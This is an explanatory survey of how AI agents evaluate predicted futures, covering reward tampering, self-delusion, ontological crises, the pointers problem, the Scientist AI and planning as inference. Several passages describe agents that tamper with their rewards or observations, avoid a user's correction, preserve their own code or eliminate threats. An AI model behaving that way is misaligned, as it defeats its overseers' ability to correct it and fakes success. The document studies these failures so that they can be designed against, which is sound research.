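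Only the fourth agent mostly avoids the box. It seeks knowledge, meaning observations that rule out as many possible environments as they can, and it can't learn much from a box that shows it its own program's output. But few people want a robot whose only goal is to learn.

An agent that fools itself may still do harm. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can fool themselves only by blocking their view of the world. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before switching on the box.

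### Scoring the model instead of the observations

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard starts by observing that people often care about things they can't currently see. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental model of them. He can also watch a film without believing its events are real.

He proposes that an agent compute its utility in two steps. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history h, which contains both its actions and its observations. The best model is the one that maximises P(h|q)ρ(q), where ρ(q) is higher for shorter programs. The agent then scores the internal states of that model:

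u(h) = Σ P(z|h,q) u(h,z), summed over all z.

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and P(z|h,q) is its probability given everything the agent has done and seen.

Suppose the delivery robot tapes the photograph over its lens while the parcel is still in its tray. The camera shows a delivered parcel, but h includes the taping, and the model predicts that image whether or not the parcel has arrived. So if the robot's probability of a delivery was 5% before, it stays at 5%. If a delivery scores 10 points, and we ignore the vase, the expected score is 0.5 points for taping up the photograph and 8 for taking the long route. The robot gains nothing by covering its lens, because the evaluator no longer scores what the camera shows.

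In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a random value, which may be the same as the old one. At each step, the agent guesses the next value of s and scores a point if it is right. It can see s, but it can also replace what it sees with a value it chooses.

- **Box off:** the agent knows that s won't change on three steps out of four, so it guesses those correctly. On the remaining step, it is right half the time. Its average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.
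- **Box always on:** the agent can't see s, so its guesses are right half the time. Its average is 0.5.

The agent therefore doesn't keep the box on. If the utility function had compared the agent's guess with its observation instead of with s, the agent could have made each observation match its guess and scored 1 every time.

To do this, the agent has to learn that s and its view of s are different things. Hibbard explains that it can learn this by overriding its view for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something outside the view must have stored it.

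Hibbard says such agents won't delude themselves because they need accurate estimates to score well. This is true in his examples, but the need for accurate estimates gives an agent only a limited reason to keep observing. In the example above, the agent needs to see s just once every four steps, so it could turn the box on for the other three without lowering its score. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer benefits from observing. Scoring the model's states removes the reward for faking observations, but it doesn't make the agent value accurate observations for their own sake.

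Hibbard admits that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He does prove that an agent of this general kind won't choose to rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The first assumption excludes the worlds in which Ring and Orseau's agents start acting to survive.

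### Which version of the evaluator should judge the future?

An outcome evaluator is usually a computer program, so its owner may update it, and a capable agent may find a way to edit it. An agent that maximizes reward has an incentive to make the evaluator give every outcome the highest score.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* is a way to remove that motive. As Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe it, the agent simulates the states that would follow from each policy and scores them with the reward function it has now. A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive,

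Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over future steps t,

where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the version of the reward function in force at that step. The alternative is to maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), where k is the present step. If the robot now loses 20 points for a broken vase, it judges every simulated future by that penalty, including futures in which it has deleted the penalty. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves.

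Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, test it on a small grid. The grid holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes stones by walking into them. At each step, its reward is

w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, so w_d should be +1 and w_r should be −1, but the agent starts with the signs reversed by mistake. If it steps on the user's square, next to its starting point, the user corrects both weights. The agent can also edit its reward function itself by stepping on either of two other squares, each of which flips the sign of one weight.

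| Stones in the goal area | Starting weights (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Corrected weights (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Tampered weights (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will receive. If it can push all three stones into the goal area, its best plan is to flip the weight for diamonds and collect everything, which brings 3 points per step.

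An agent that uses its current function scores every future by the starting weights. Flipping the weight for diamonds no longer helps, because under the starting weights all three stones together score only 1 point, while two rocks score 2. How the agent treats the user still depends on what it predicts about its own later behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues describe two designs.

One design takes into account that a changed reward function will change what the agent does later. Everitt and colleagues call it *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time inconsistency. The agent predicts that it will later collect the diamond, worth −1 by its present weights, if it meets the user, and two rocks, worth 2, if it doesn't. So it walks around the user and gathers the rocks. This illustrates Stephen Omohundro's argument that agents will try to preserve their goals.

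The *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will never change. It predicts a score of 2 whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to make a detour. It passes the user, receives the corrected weights, plans again and gathers the diamond.

| Agent | How it scores the future | What it does about the user | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will receive | Avoids correction and flips a weight itself | Rocks and the diamond |
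| TI-considering | By its present function, expecting later selves to follow theirs | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | By its present function, as if later selves would share it | Accepts correction | The diamond |

The TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to being corrected, so if the user stood in a far corner of the grid, it would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks instead. If it is corrected halfway through the job, it may also undo its own work by pushing rocks back out of the goal area. It would also accept accidental changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

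They also spell out three assumptions behind these results:

- **The reward function is private**, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, as FairBot reads its opponent's code, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **The reward function reveals nothing about how the world works.** Otherwise a TI-considering agent might provoke the user into changing it, because the change would contain useful information. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption.
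- **The reward function scores only states of the world**, and not which reward function the agent has.

Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's true wishes as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about them. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. This fixes the indifference, but the agent may go too far to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcibly interrogates its user. The approach also depends on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to wishes. If those are wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

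### Tampering with the input

A robot tampers with its reward function, the rule that turns a description of the world into a score, if it changes its penalty for a broken vase from 20 to 0. If it instead tapes a photograph over its lens, it leaves the rule unchanged but tampers with the rule's input, the description of the world. Everitt and colleagues give another example of input tampering, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

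Scoring the future with the current function doesn't stop this, because the photograph also gets the highest score under that function. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

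Hibbard's proposal deals with this version of the problem by calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, because the agent knows that it put the fake ones there. Everitt and colleagues add a condition that his examples leave implicit. A world model that learns by predicting observations needs to track the real diamonds only if they could affect something the agent may see later. On the grid they can, because trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes and clears the view. If the real diamonds could never affect a later observation, the model could leave them out, and the reward function would have no beliefs about them to evaluate.

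An agent also has less incentive to fool itself if it shares a camera with its reward function, because blocking the camera would deprive it of information it needs for planning. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can block that one and still see where it is going.

An agent can combine the two defences by scoring its beliefs with its current reward function. Under the assumptions above, it then has no reason to tamper with the function or its input, but a bad plan may still score well even when both are intact. Somebody also has to write a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, and has to do so before the agent has learned its model.

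### Matching a goal to a learned model

The designer of a hand-written model can refer to the vase by name, but the numbers in a latent state of a learned model such as LeWorldModel have no labels, so its designer needs another way to pick out the vase.

Hibbard's solution is to write the goal as a description, which the agent matches to something in its model once it has learned one. In the example with s, the description is "the environment variable that is observed", and s fits it. For a more realistic agent, he suggests a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer could supply John Smith's name, address, photographs and recordings, and the agent would look for something in its model that fits them all. It would also have to recognise whether he is healthy.

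If the description fits nothing in the model, or fits several things, Hibbard says the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He accepts that the method can't work in arbitrary environments, because every description assumes something about the world. But he expects it to work for agents in the physical world, because designers know a lot about that world. He leaves the matching to pattern-recognition software, so a poor match could bring back the original problem. For example, an agent that matched "John Smith" to his photograph would have reason to look after the photograph instead of the man.

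A reward function that matches the agent's model can also stop working when the agent learns more. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of state 1 would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world hasn't changed.

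A TI-considering agent can foresee this. To protect its goal, it may try to keep its world model from changing, or make sure its reward function changes to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive, so it keeps learning and may end up pursuing a different goal. An agent that judges predicted states may therefore have a reason to resist new knowledge. An agent that judges raw observations doesn't have this reason, because its observations keep the same format however much it learns.

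### Ontological crises

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model contains. In an *ontological crisis*, the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may no longer make sense. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a person who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is still stated in terms of atoms, so it can't tell which of the states it now predicts are good. The agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its observations,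 as AIXI does, but de Blanc rejects this because people build agents to change the world and because an agent may manipulate a reward signal.

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model back into states of the old one. A map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the agent scores the new state by its expected utility under the old utility function U. The new utility function is therefore U∘φ. A second map runs from the old model to the new one. With a good pair of maps, translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting in the original model. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to observe. De Blanc adds up the errors in all these predictions and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

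He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs of the search, the best map was:

| New square | Old square it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
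| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3, one step from the right end, the same map would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3, the middle of the corridor, a utility of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implies that standing in the middle is half as good. The map provides no way to tell whether the agent's owner would accept this result.

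De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Another limit, which doesn't appear in the corridor example, is that the method finds new states to represent something in the old model even if that thing never existed. This happens because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to 1, so every new state stands for some mixture of old ones.

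### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects any AI that tries to do what people want, even if its own model never changes. People mostly care about *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to smile, and this includes strangers they will never meet. The inputs to human values are therefore things like trees, cars and other people, as they appear in human models of the world, rather than observations. Nor are the inputs complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values long before they had heard of quantum fields.

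Some of those things may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't be enough. But if ghosts don't exist, the AI can't make them happier. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means.

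Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a massacre the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want massacres to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its actions, but they would have to predict the effects, and they may lack the knowledge or even the concepts to do so. Someone from before modern science, for example, could hardly judge a plan that involved genetic engineering.

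The AI therefore has two bad options. If it plans with the human's model, its predictions will be worse and its plans may fail. It can instead plan with its own, better model, which may not include the things the human values. The same problem applies to Richard Ngo's goal-models, since a picture of how the world should be also consists of somebody's concepts.

### When concepts carry over

Some concepts seem to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is also present in another agent's model. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

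- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, one part of the world tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

The main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can measure it in any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the detailed state of one portion from that of another far away.

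Suppose Alice's variable is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition. Bob's variable must then contain everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because she can read it from either part, so Bob's variable must determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee holds only for natural variables. Bob could use a complete description of either part as his variable, since both descriptions trivially meet the mediation condition. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone.

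The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common. When they flip it 1,000 more times, the same side is nearly always more common again. Someone else thinks only about the coin's exact bias. According to the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

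This partly resolves de Blanc's crisis. An agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature doesn't need to find atoms in its new model. If both models make the same predictions about separate portions of the air, and the new one explains what those portions have in common, then the new model's variables determine the temperature, whatever those variables are. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find it.

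However, the theorem covers only the parts of the world on which the old and new models agree, and agents usually adopt a new model because the old one predicted something wrongly. Wentworth and Lorell also note that natural variables don't always exist. The happiness of ghosts probably isn't one, since nobody can infer it reliably from two separate parts of the world, but a parcel's location seems much more promising.

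Research on this question continues. In the September 2026 talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat proposed a model with many latent variables, each identified by the observations it contributes to. The model is meant to explain why different neural networks learn concepts that at least partly correspond to each other's and to people's.

Even if an AI's model contains the right concept, the evaluator has to find it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes searching the model for the person the AI should serve. The AI would use everything it has learned about that person to estimate how they behave in many situations. It would then look for a simple utility function that this behaviour serves much better than random behaviour would, and plan with that function. The function would take the model's latent states as input, so nobody would have to translate it into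 the model's terms. But its authors don't know how to pick out one person, or any other agent, inside a neural network. The search might find a chess program or a thermometer instead, because these pursue simpler goals more effectively than people do. And if the model's concepts differ greatly from human ones, the simplest utility function in its terms could be strange.

The problem may be easier with language models, which learn from human writing. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a concept that different minds would share, the AI safety researcher davidad says that the leading models came to understand goodness somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is one researcher's impression, but if it is right, those models already contain the concept. A planner would still need an evaluator that reads the concept correctly and continues to do so after further training.

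### When nothing corresponds

Suppose a family asks a household robot to leave food out to keep their ancestors' ghosts content, and the robot's improved model of the world contains no ghosts. The robot could drop the goal, keep putting out food as a custom, or decide that the family really wants to honour their ancestors' memory. It can't choose among these using its predictions alone, because all three are consistent with the facts.

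One reply to *The Pointers Problem* is that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for such cases. People have plenty of experience valuing things that turn out not to exist, and they have views about how to deal with it. The AI should learn those views and revise values in ways people would endorse on reflection. The robot might then ask the family, or work out what the family would want after learning the truth.

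The same commenter argues that an AI shouldn't simply replace a person's beliefs with its own. Even an AI with a perfect utility function can make plans that nobody should trust if it believes the moon is made of blue cheese. The commenter wants the AI to start from beliefs that people would endorse, and points out that nothing is lost where people already trust the AI's model, because an AI that began with their beliefs would come to trust that model too. But learning what people would endorse is hard, and people in the same family may disagree about the ghosts.

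Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, suggests treating the old model as limited evidence. School students learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is wrong but useful. A student who took every detail as fact would learn the errors too. Demski's agent therefore makes only a soft update when a simpler model supports a claim. For example, it might double the claim's odds from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%.

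If the agent doubled the odds every time the old model repeated a claim, it would soon be certain the claim was true, even if the old model was mistaken. Demski limits the old model's total influence to prevent this. If the limit were a factor of four, the odds could never rise above 8:1, a probability of 89%, however often the old model supported the claim. The robot could treat its original evaluator as evidence in the same way, so that it would learn something about what the family values from "leave food for the ghosts" without treating it as decisive. Demski doesn't specify how to measure the total influence or how large it should be, and expects the method to give no extra help in situations unlike those in the training data.

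## Should an agent's goals affect which futures it simulates?

So far, the delivery robot has predicted where each route leads and then judged the results. But its goals can also affect its predictions, which can cause problems even if its evaluator reads the world model correctly. Goals can direct *attention* by determining which futures the robot simulates and how thoroughly. They can also change *likelihoods* by making the robot treat a future as more probable because it is good, or less probable because it is bad.

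Suppose the robot simulates each route 500 times but simulates waiting only ten times, because waiting has never looked promising. Its estimate for waiting will be less precise but not systematically too high or too low, and the robot will use much less computation.

Suppose instead that the robot's training counts every trip with an unbroken vase twice, because its owner likes those trips. The predicted risk on the short route falls from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 5.3%. On the long route, it falls from 1% to 0.5%. The short route now scores 8.4 and the long one 7.9, so the robot takes the short route and breaks vases more often than it would if its training had counted every trip once.

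An agent that simulates some futures more often than others can also misjudge how likely they are. Suppose the robot wants to study accidents, so it makes 50 of its 100 simulated trips on the short route end in one. If it estimates the risk by counting accidents, it gets 50%. To correct this, it can weight each simulated trip by the real probability of its outcome divided by the rate at which that outcome was sampled. Each accident then counts for 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and each safe trip for 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which brings the estimate back to 10%. Weighting can't correct for futures that the robot never simulates.

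### The case for separation

The case for keeping goals out of people's forecasts rests mostly on personal observation. Someone who badly wants a business to succeed may refuse to imagine it failing, perhaps by dismissing failure as too unlikely to consider, and so be unprepared for problems they could have foreseen. The alternative is to imagine every outcome as neutrally as possible, including the awful ones, and to apply preferences only when choosing what to do now. They only predict their later choices for now, because they will know more when they make them. This argument is plausible, but people who notice that they avoid imagining failure can't easily tell how much harm it did.

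Deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to build the separation into AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. Ideally, each question has one correct probability given the data, so the system can't choose an answer based on the effects it would have.

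*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later description from Bengio's organisation LawZero, divides the work between a generator and an estimator. The generator proposes hypotheses and directs attention to what seems relevant, while the estimator gives the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument from the generator. This division is similar to the distinction between attention and likelihoods. One weakness is that the generator could leave a danger out of the reasoning altogether by never raising it.

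The training is meant to keep the estimator neutral. The designers first label the data with who said what, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever shape the Earth is. The system then has to infer the shape from all the evidence. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth posts, the system would learn more about the people who write them but wouldn't necessarily assign their claim a higher probability.

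The other feature is *consequence invariance*, meaning training never rewards or selects an estimator for the effects of its predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the estimator learns from a fixed dataset. If a published forecast changes the world, those changes can enter the data for a later training run, but they can't affect the current one.

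Even a neutral forecaster may have to choose between forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is 2%, but a 95% chance if it is 95%, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one. Bengio and colleagues have the estimator answer only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 95%. Separate code then chooses what to publish by explicit rules that people can inspect, and these rules can favour the safer forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. They add that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

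Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The estimators that a random starting point could produce can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such answers. The limit depends on both arguments, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the estimator.

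*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't work out what causes what without taking actions or making causal assumptions. The human driver's records illustrate the problem, since they made the short route look safer than it was. But the Scientist AI could learn from other people's experiments without acting, because its data would include them. The objection is stronger where nobody has run the right experiment. If two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. That may be acceptable when it is checking other agents' actions, which is one of its intended uses, but it would slow research.

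### When prediction and choice depend on each other

Separating prediction from choice is easy for an agent that compares three complete plans. An agent has to assemble a larger plan from parts, and it must then predict some of its own choices while it is still making others. Suppose someone organising a conference has to book a hall and decide whether to have a famous speaker, with these payoffs:

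| | Famous speaker | No famous speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Large hall | 10 | 2 |
| Small hall | 3 | 6 |

The organiser thinks about the hall first. If they put the chance of having the speaker at 30%, the large hall is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and the small one 5.1, so they book the small hall. It then makes sense to do without the speaker. If they put the chance at 50%, the large hall is worth 6 and the small one 4.5, so they book the large hall, and having the speaker makes sense. Either way, the forecast helps bring about the choice it predicts.

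The organiser could compare all four combinations and choose the best, but 30 yes-or-no decisions would give over a billion combinations. People seem to deal with this by switching between parts of the plan, treating one as settled while they work on another and then reopening it. On this view, any agent with large plans has to mix prediction and choice to some extent.

This seems right about the agent's own choices, but it doesn't justify wishful forecasts about anything else. The organiser can choose to invite the speaker but can't choose whether the speaker accepts. If the chance of acceptance is 20%, the large hall is worth only 3.6 and the small one 5.4, so an organiser who treats acceptance as settled will book the wrong hall. A firm commitment sometimes changes what others do, as when two FairBots cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Even then, the agent needs to forecast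 accurately how much difference its commitment makes.

### Planning by assuming success

Some designs merge prediction and choice deliberately. In *planning as inference*, the agent doesn't ask what each action would lead to. It assumes that it has succeeded and works out what it probably did:

1. Add a variable for "success" to the world model.
2. Assume that success has happened.
3. Calculate how probable each action is, given that assumption.

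By Bayes' rule, the answer is

P(a|success) = P(success|a) P(a) / P(success),

where P(a) is the probability of the action before assuming success. The attraction is that any method for calculating probabilities in a large model then becomes a method for finding plans.

An agent can favor a worse action because P(a), the action's frequency in the data it learns from, is high. Suppose success means having an extra $1,000 by Friday. Working overtime achieves this 80% of the time, and buying a ticket in a generous lottery achieves it 30% of the time. The agent learns from records of 1,000 people, 900 of whom bought a ticket and 100 of whom worked overtime. Of these, 270 ticket buyers and 80 overtime workers succeeded, so the lottery accounts for 77% of the 350 successes. An agent that does what most successful people did will buy a ticket, even though overtime is far more likely to work.

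The agent can fix this by asking how often each action leads to success, instead of what share of successes came from each action. It can do this by giving both actions the same P(a). It then compares the success rates, 0.8 and 0.3, and chooses overtime.

Equal starting probabilities aren't enough when success comes in degrees. A common approach makes the probability of "success" proportional to e^U, where U is the outcome's score. Suppose overtime now brings 1 point for certain, while a ticket brings 2 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.8. Overtime gets a weight of e¹ = 2.72. The ticket gets 0.4 × e² + 0.6 × e⁰ = 3.56, so the agent prefers the ticket despite its lower average. The assumption of success also raises the predicted chance that the ticket wins from 40% to 83%, so the agent's goal has changed its forecast of a lottery it can't influence.

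The designer can prevent this by holding the lottery's odds fixed, so that assuming success changes only the probabilities of the actions. Each action's weight is then e raised to the power of its average score, or e^1 = 2.72 for overtime and e^0.8 = 2.23 for the ticket.

### Decision transformers

A *decision transformer* applies much the same idea with the type of neural network used in language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training it on recordings of states, actions and the total reward still to come. To use it, an engineer enters a high target reward, and the network predicts the action that would normally go with that reward, without a search or a separate world model.

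A network asked for a particular score also copies gambles that succeeded by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with two gambles and a safe action that always earns 1 point. One of the gambles earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. The training data contains each action equally often, so among the recordings that earned exactly 1 point, two thirds show the safe action and one third show that gamble. A network asked for 1 point therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because recordings of lost gambles never match the request.

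Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can consistently reach a target if and only if assuming the target leaves the predicted behaviour of the environment unchanged. Working overtime meets this condition, but winning the lottery does not, because assuming a win changes the predicted draw.

Their repair, called ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did and contain no information about its luck. It then labels each recording with its group's average reward, so an engineer asks for a high average instead of a high result. In the example, all the recordings of the losing gamble would get −2.5, including the wins. They compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, which learns the value of each action. The best possible score on each task is 1:

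| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Many standard tests involve little or no chance, so the problem doesn't show up in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof that asking for high rewards finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including a nearly predictable environment and data that covers expert behaviour. It adds that methods based on value estimates can join the good halves of two recordings if both pass through the same state.

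### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain brains, goes further and writes preferences as probabilities. The agent has a distribution C(o) that is high for the outcomes it prefers. It chooses the plan π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − Σ Q(o|π) ln C(o), summed over outcomes o.

Q(o|π) is the forecast of what the agent will observe if it follows the plan. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. The last sum is the preferred-outcome term, in which ln C(o) serves as a score.

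For the delivery robot, suppose C gives 90% to a delivery with the vase whole, 9% to no delivery with the vase whole, and 1% to a broken vase. If the robot will see the outcome clearly, G measures how far the robot's forecast for each option is from this distribution. G is 0.16 for the short route, 0.05 for the long route and 2.41 for waiting, so the robot takes the long route, which has the lowest G.

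However, a perfect route that always delivers and never breaks anything would score 0.11, worse than the long route. The formula rewards the robot for matching the preferred distribution, including its 9% of failed deliveries. It also gives credit for uncertain outcomes, because the robot learns from seeing how they turn out. If the designer raises the 90% to 99.9%, the perfect route scores best.

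Writing preferences as probabilities doesn't have to distort the forecast, because the forecast (Q) and the preferences (C) are separate terms in the formula. But the designer has to make sure the robot doesn't use one as the other. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of having delivered the parcel, and its camera image is too blurred to tell. If it used its 90% preference for delivery as its prior belief that it had delivered the parcel, it would conclude that it had probably succeeded.

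### What people leave out

People don't simulate every future either. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost points, and a trial lasted two to eight moves, so there were up to 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140 points, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Volunteers sometimes had to take a large loss to reach a large gain.

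The volunteers tended to stop exploring a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, which researchers call *pruning*. A model in which people looked ahead to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which added pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had previously paid well, predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

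In the group whose large loss was 140, people lost no points by pruning, because an equally good sequence always avoided that loss. Pruning did lose points in the other two groups, but people there pruned just as much. Huys and colleagues therefore see pruning as a reflex instead of a calculated way to save effort.

*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found the same habit in 30 people with depression and 31 without. The healthy participants stopped at a large loss roughly 60% of the time. The two groups pruned equally, although the earlier study had linked pruning to mild depressive symptoms in healthy people. An exaggerated dislike of losses can't explain the pruning, because the participants gave the large gain about three times as much weight as the large loss.

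Pruning limits which outcomes a person considers, but it also distorts the forecast, because the models count anything after the loss as zero once the person stops there. A plan that loses 70 points and then gains 140 is worth 70. To someone who stops at the loss 60% of the time, it is worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 on average, so a plan that gains nothing looks better. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a planner that uses estimates stored from experience for the outcomes it doesn't simulate. With a stored estimate of 100 for what follows the loss, the same plan would be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 46 on average.

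*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people also skip unlikely branches. Its players steered a spaceship between planets, and some outcomes had only a 5% chance. Skipping unlikely branches usually does less harm than pruning after losses, because an unlikely outcome adds little to the average. But it is dangerous when the outcome is terrible, since a 1% chance of losing 2,000 points is as bad on average as losing 20 for certain.

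### Which actions are worth simulating?

When people imagine what they or others might have done, they mostly think of good options. Someone who sees an insult start an argument may imagine a more tactful remark, but few people who hear a tactful remark imagine an insult in its place. In *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, Icard, Cushman and Knobe used computer simulations to test whether this habit is useful.

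Their agents had 10, 25 or 100 possible actions, each with its own chance of success. An agent could practise on up to 80 trials, four fifths of them imagined, before it had to choose. The agents differed only in what they imagined:

- **Good actions:** usually the ones with the highest estimated chance of success. An action rated 0.8 came up about 20 times as often as one rated 0.5.
- **Bad actions:** usually the ones with the lowest estimates.
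- **Unexplored actions:** whichever would provide the most information.
- **Good and unexplored actions:** a mixture, using the same kind of bonus for rarely tried actions as tree search.
- **Random actions.**

The mixture did best in almost every setting. Imagining good actions generally beat imagining unexplored ones, even though exploring gives a more accurate picture overall. An agent has to tell the best action from the second best, and knowing which of the bad actions is worst doesn't help it do that.

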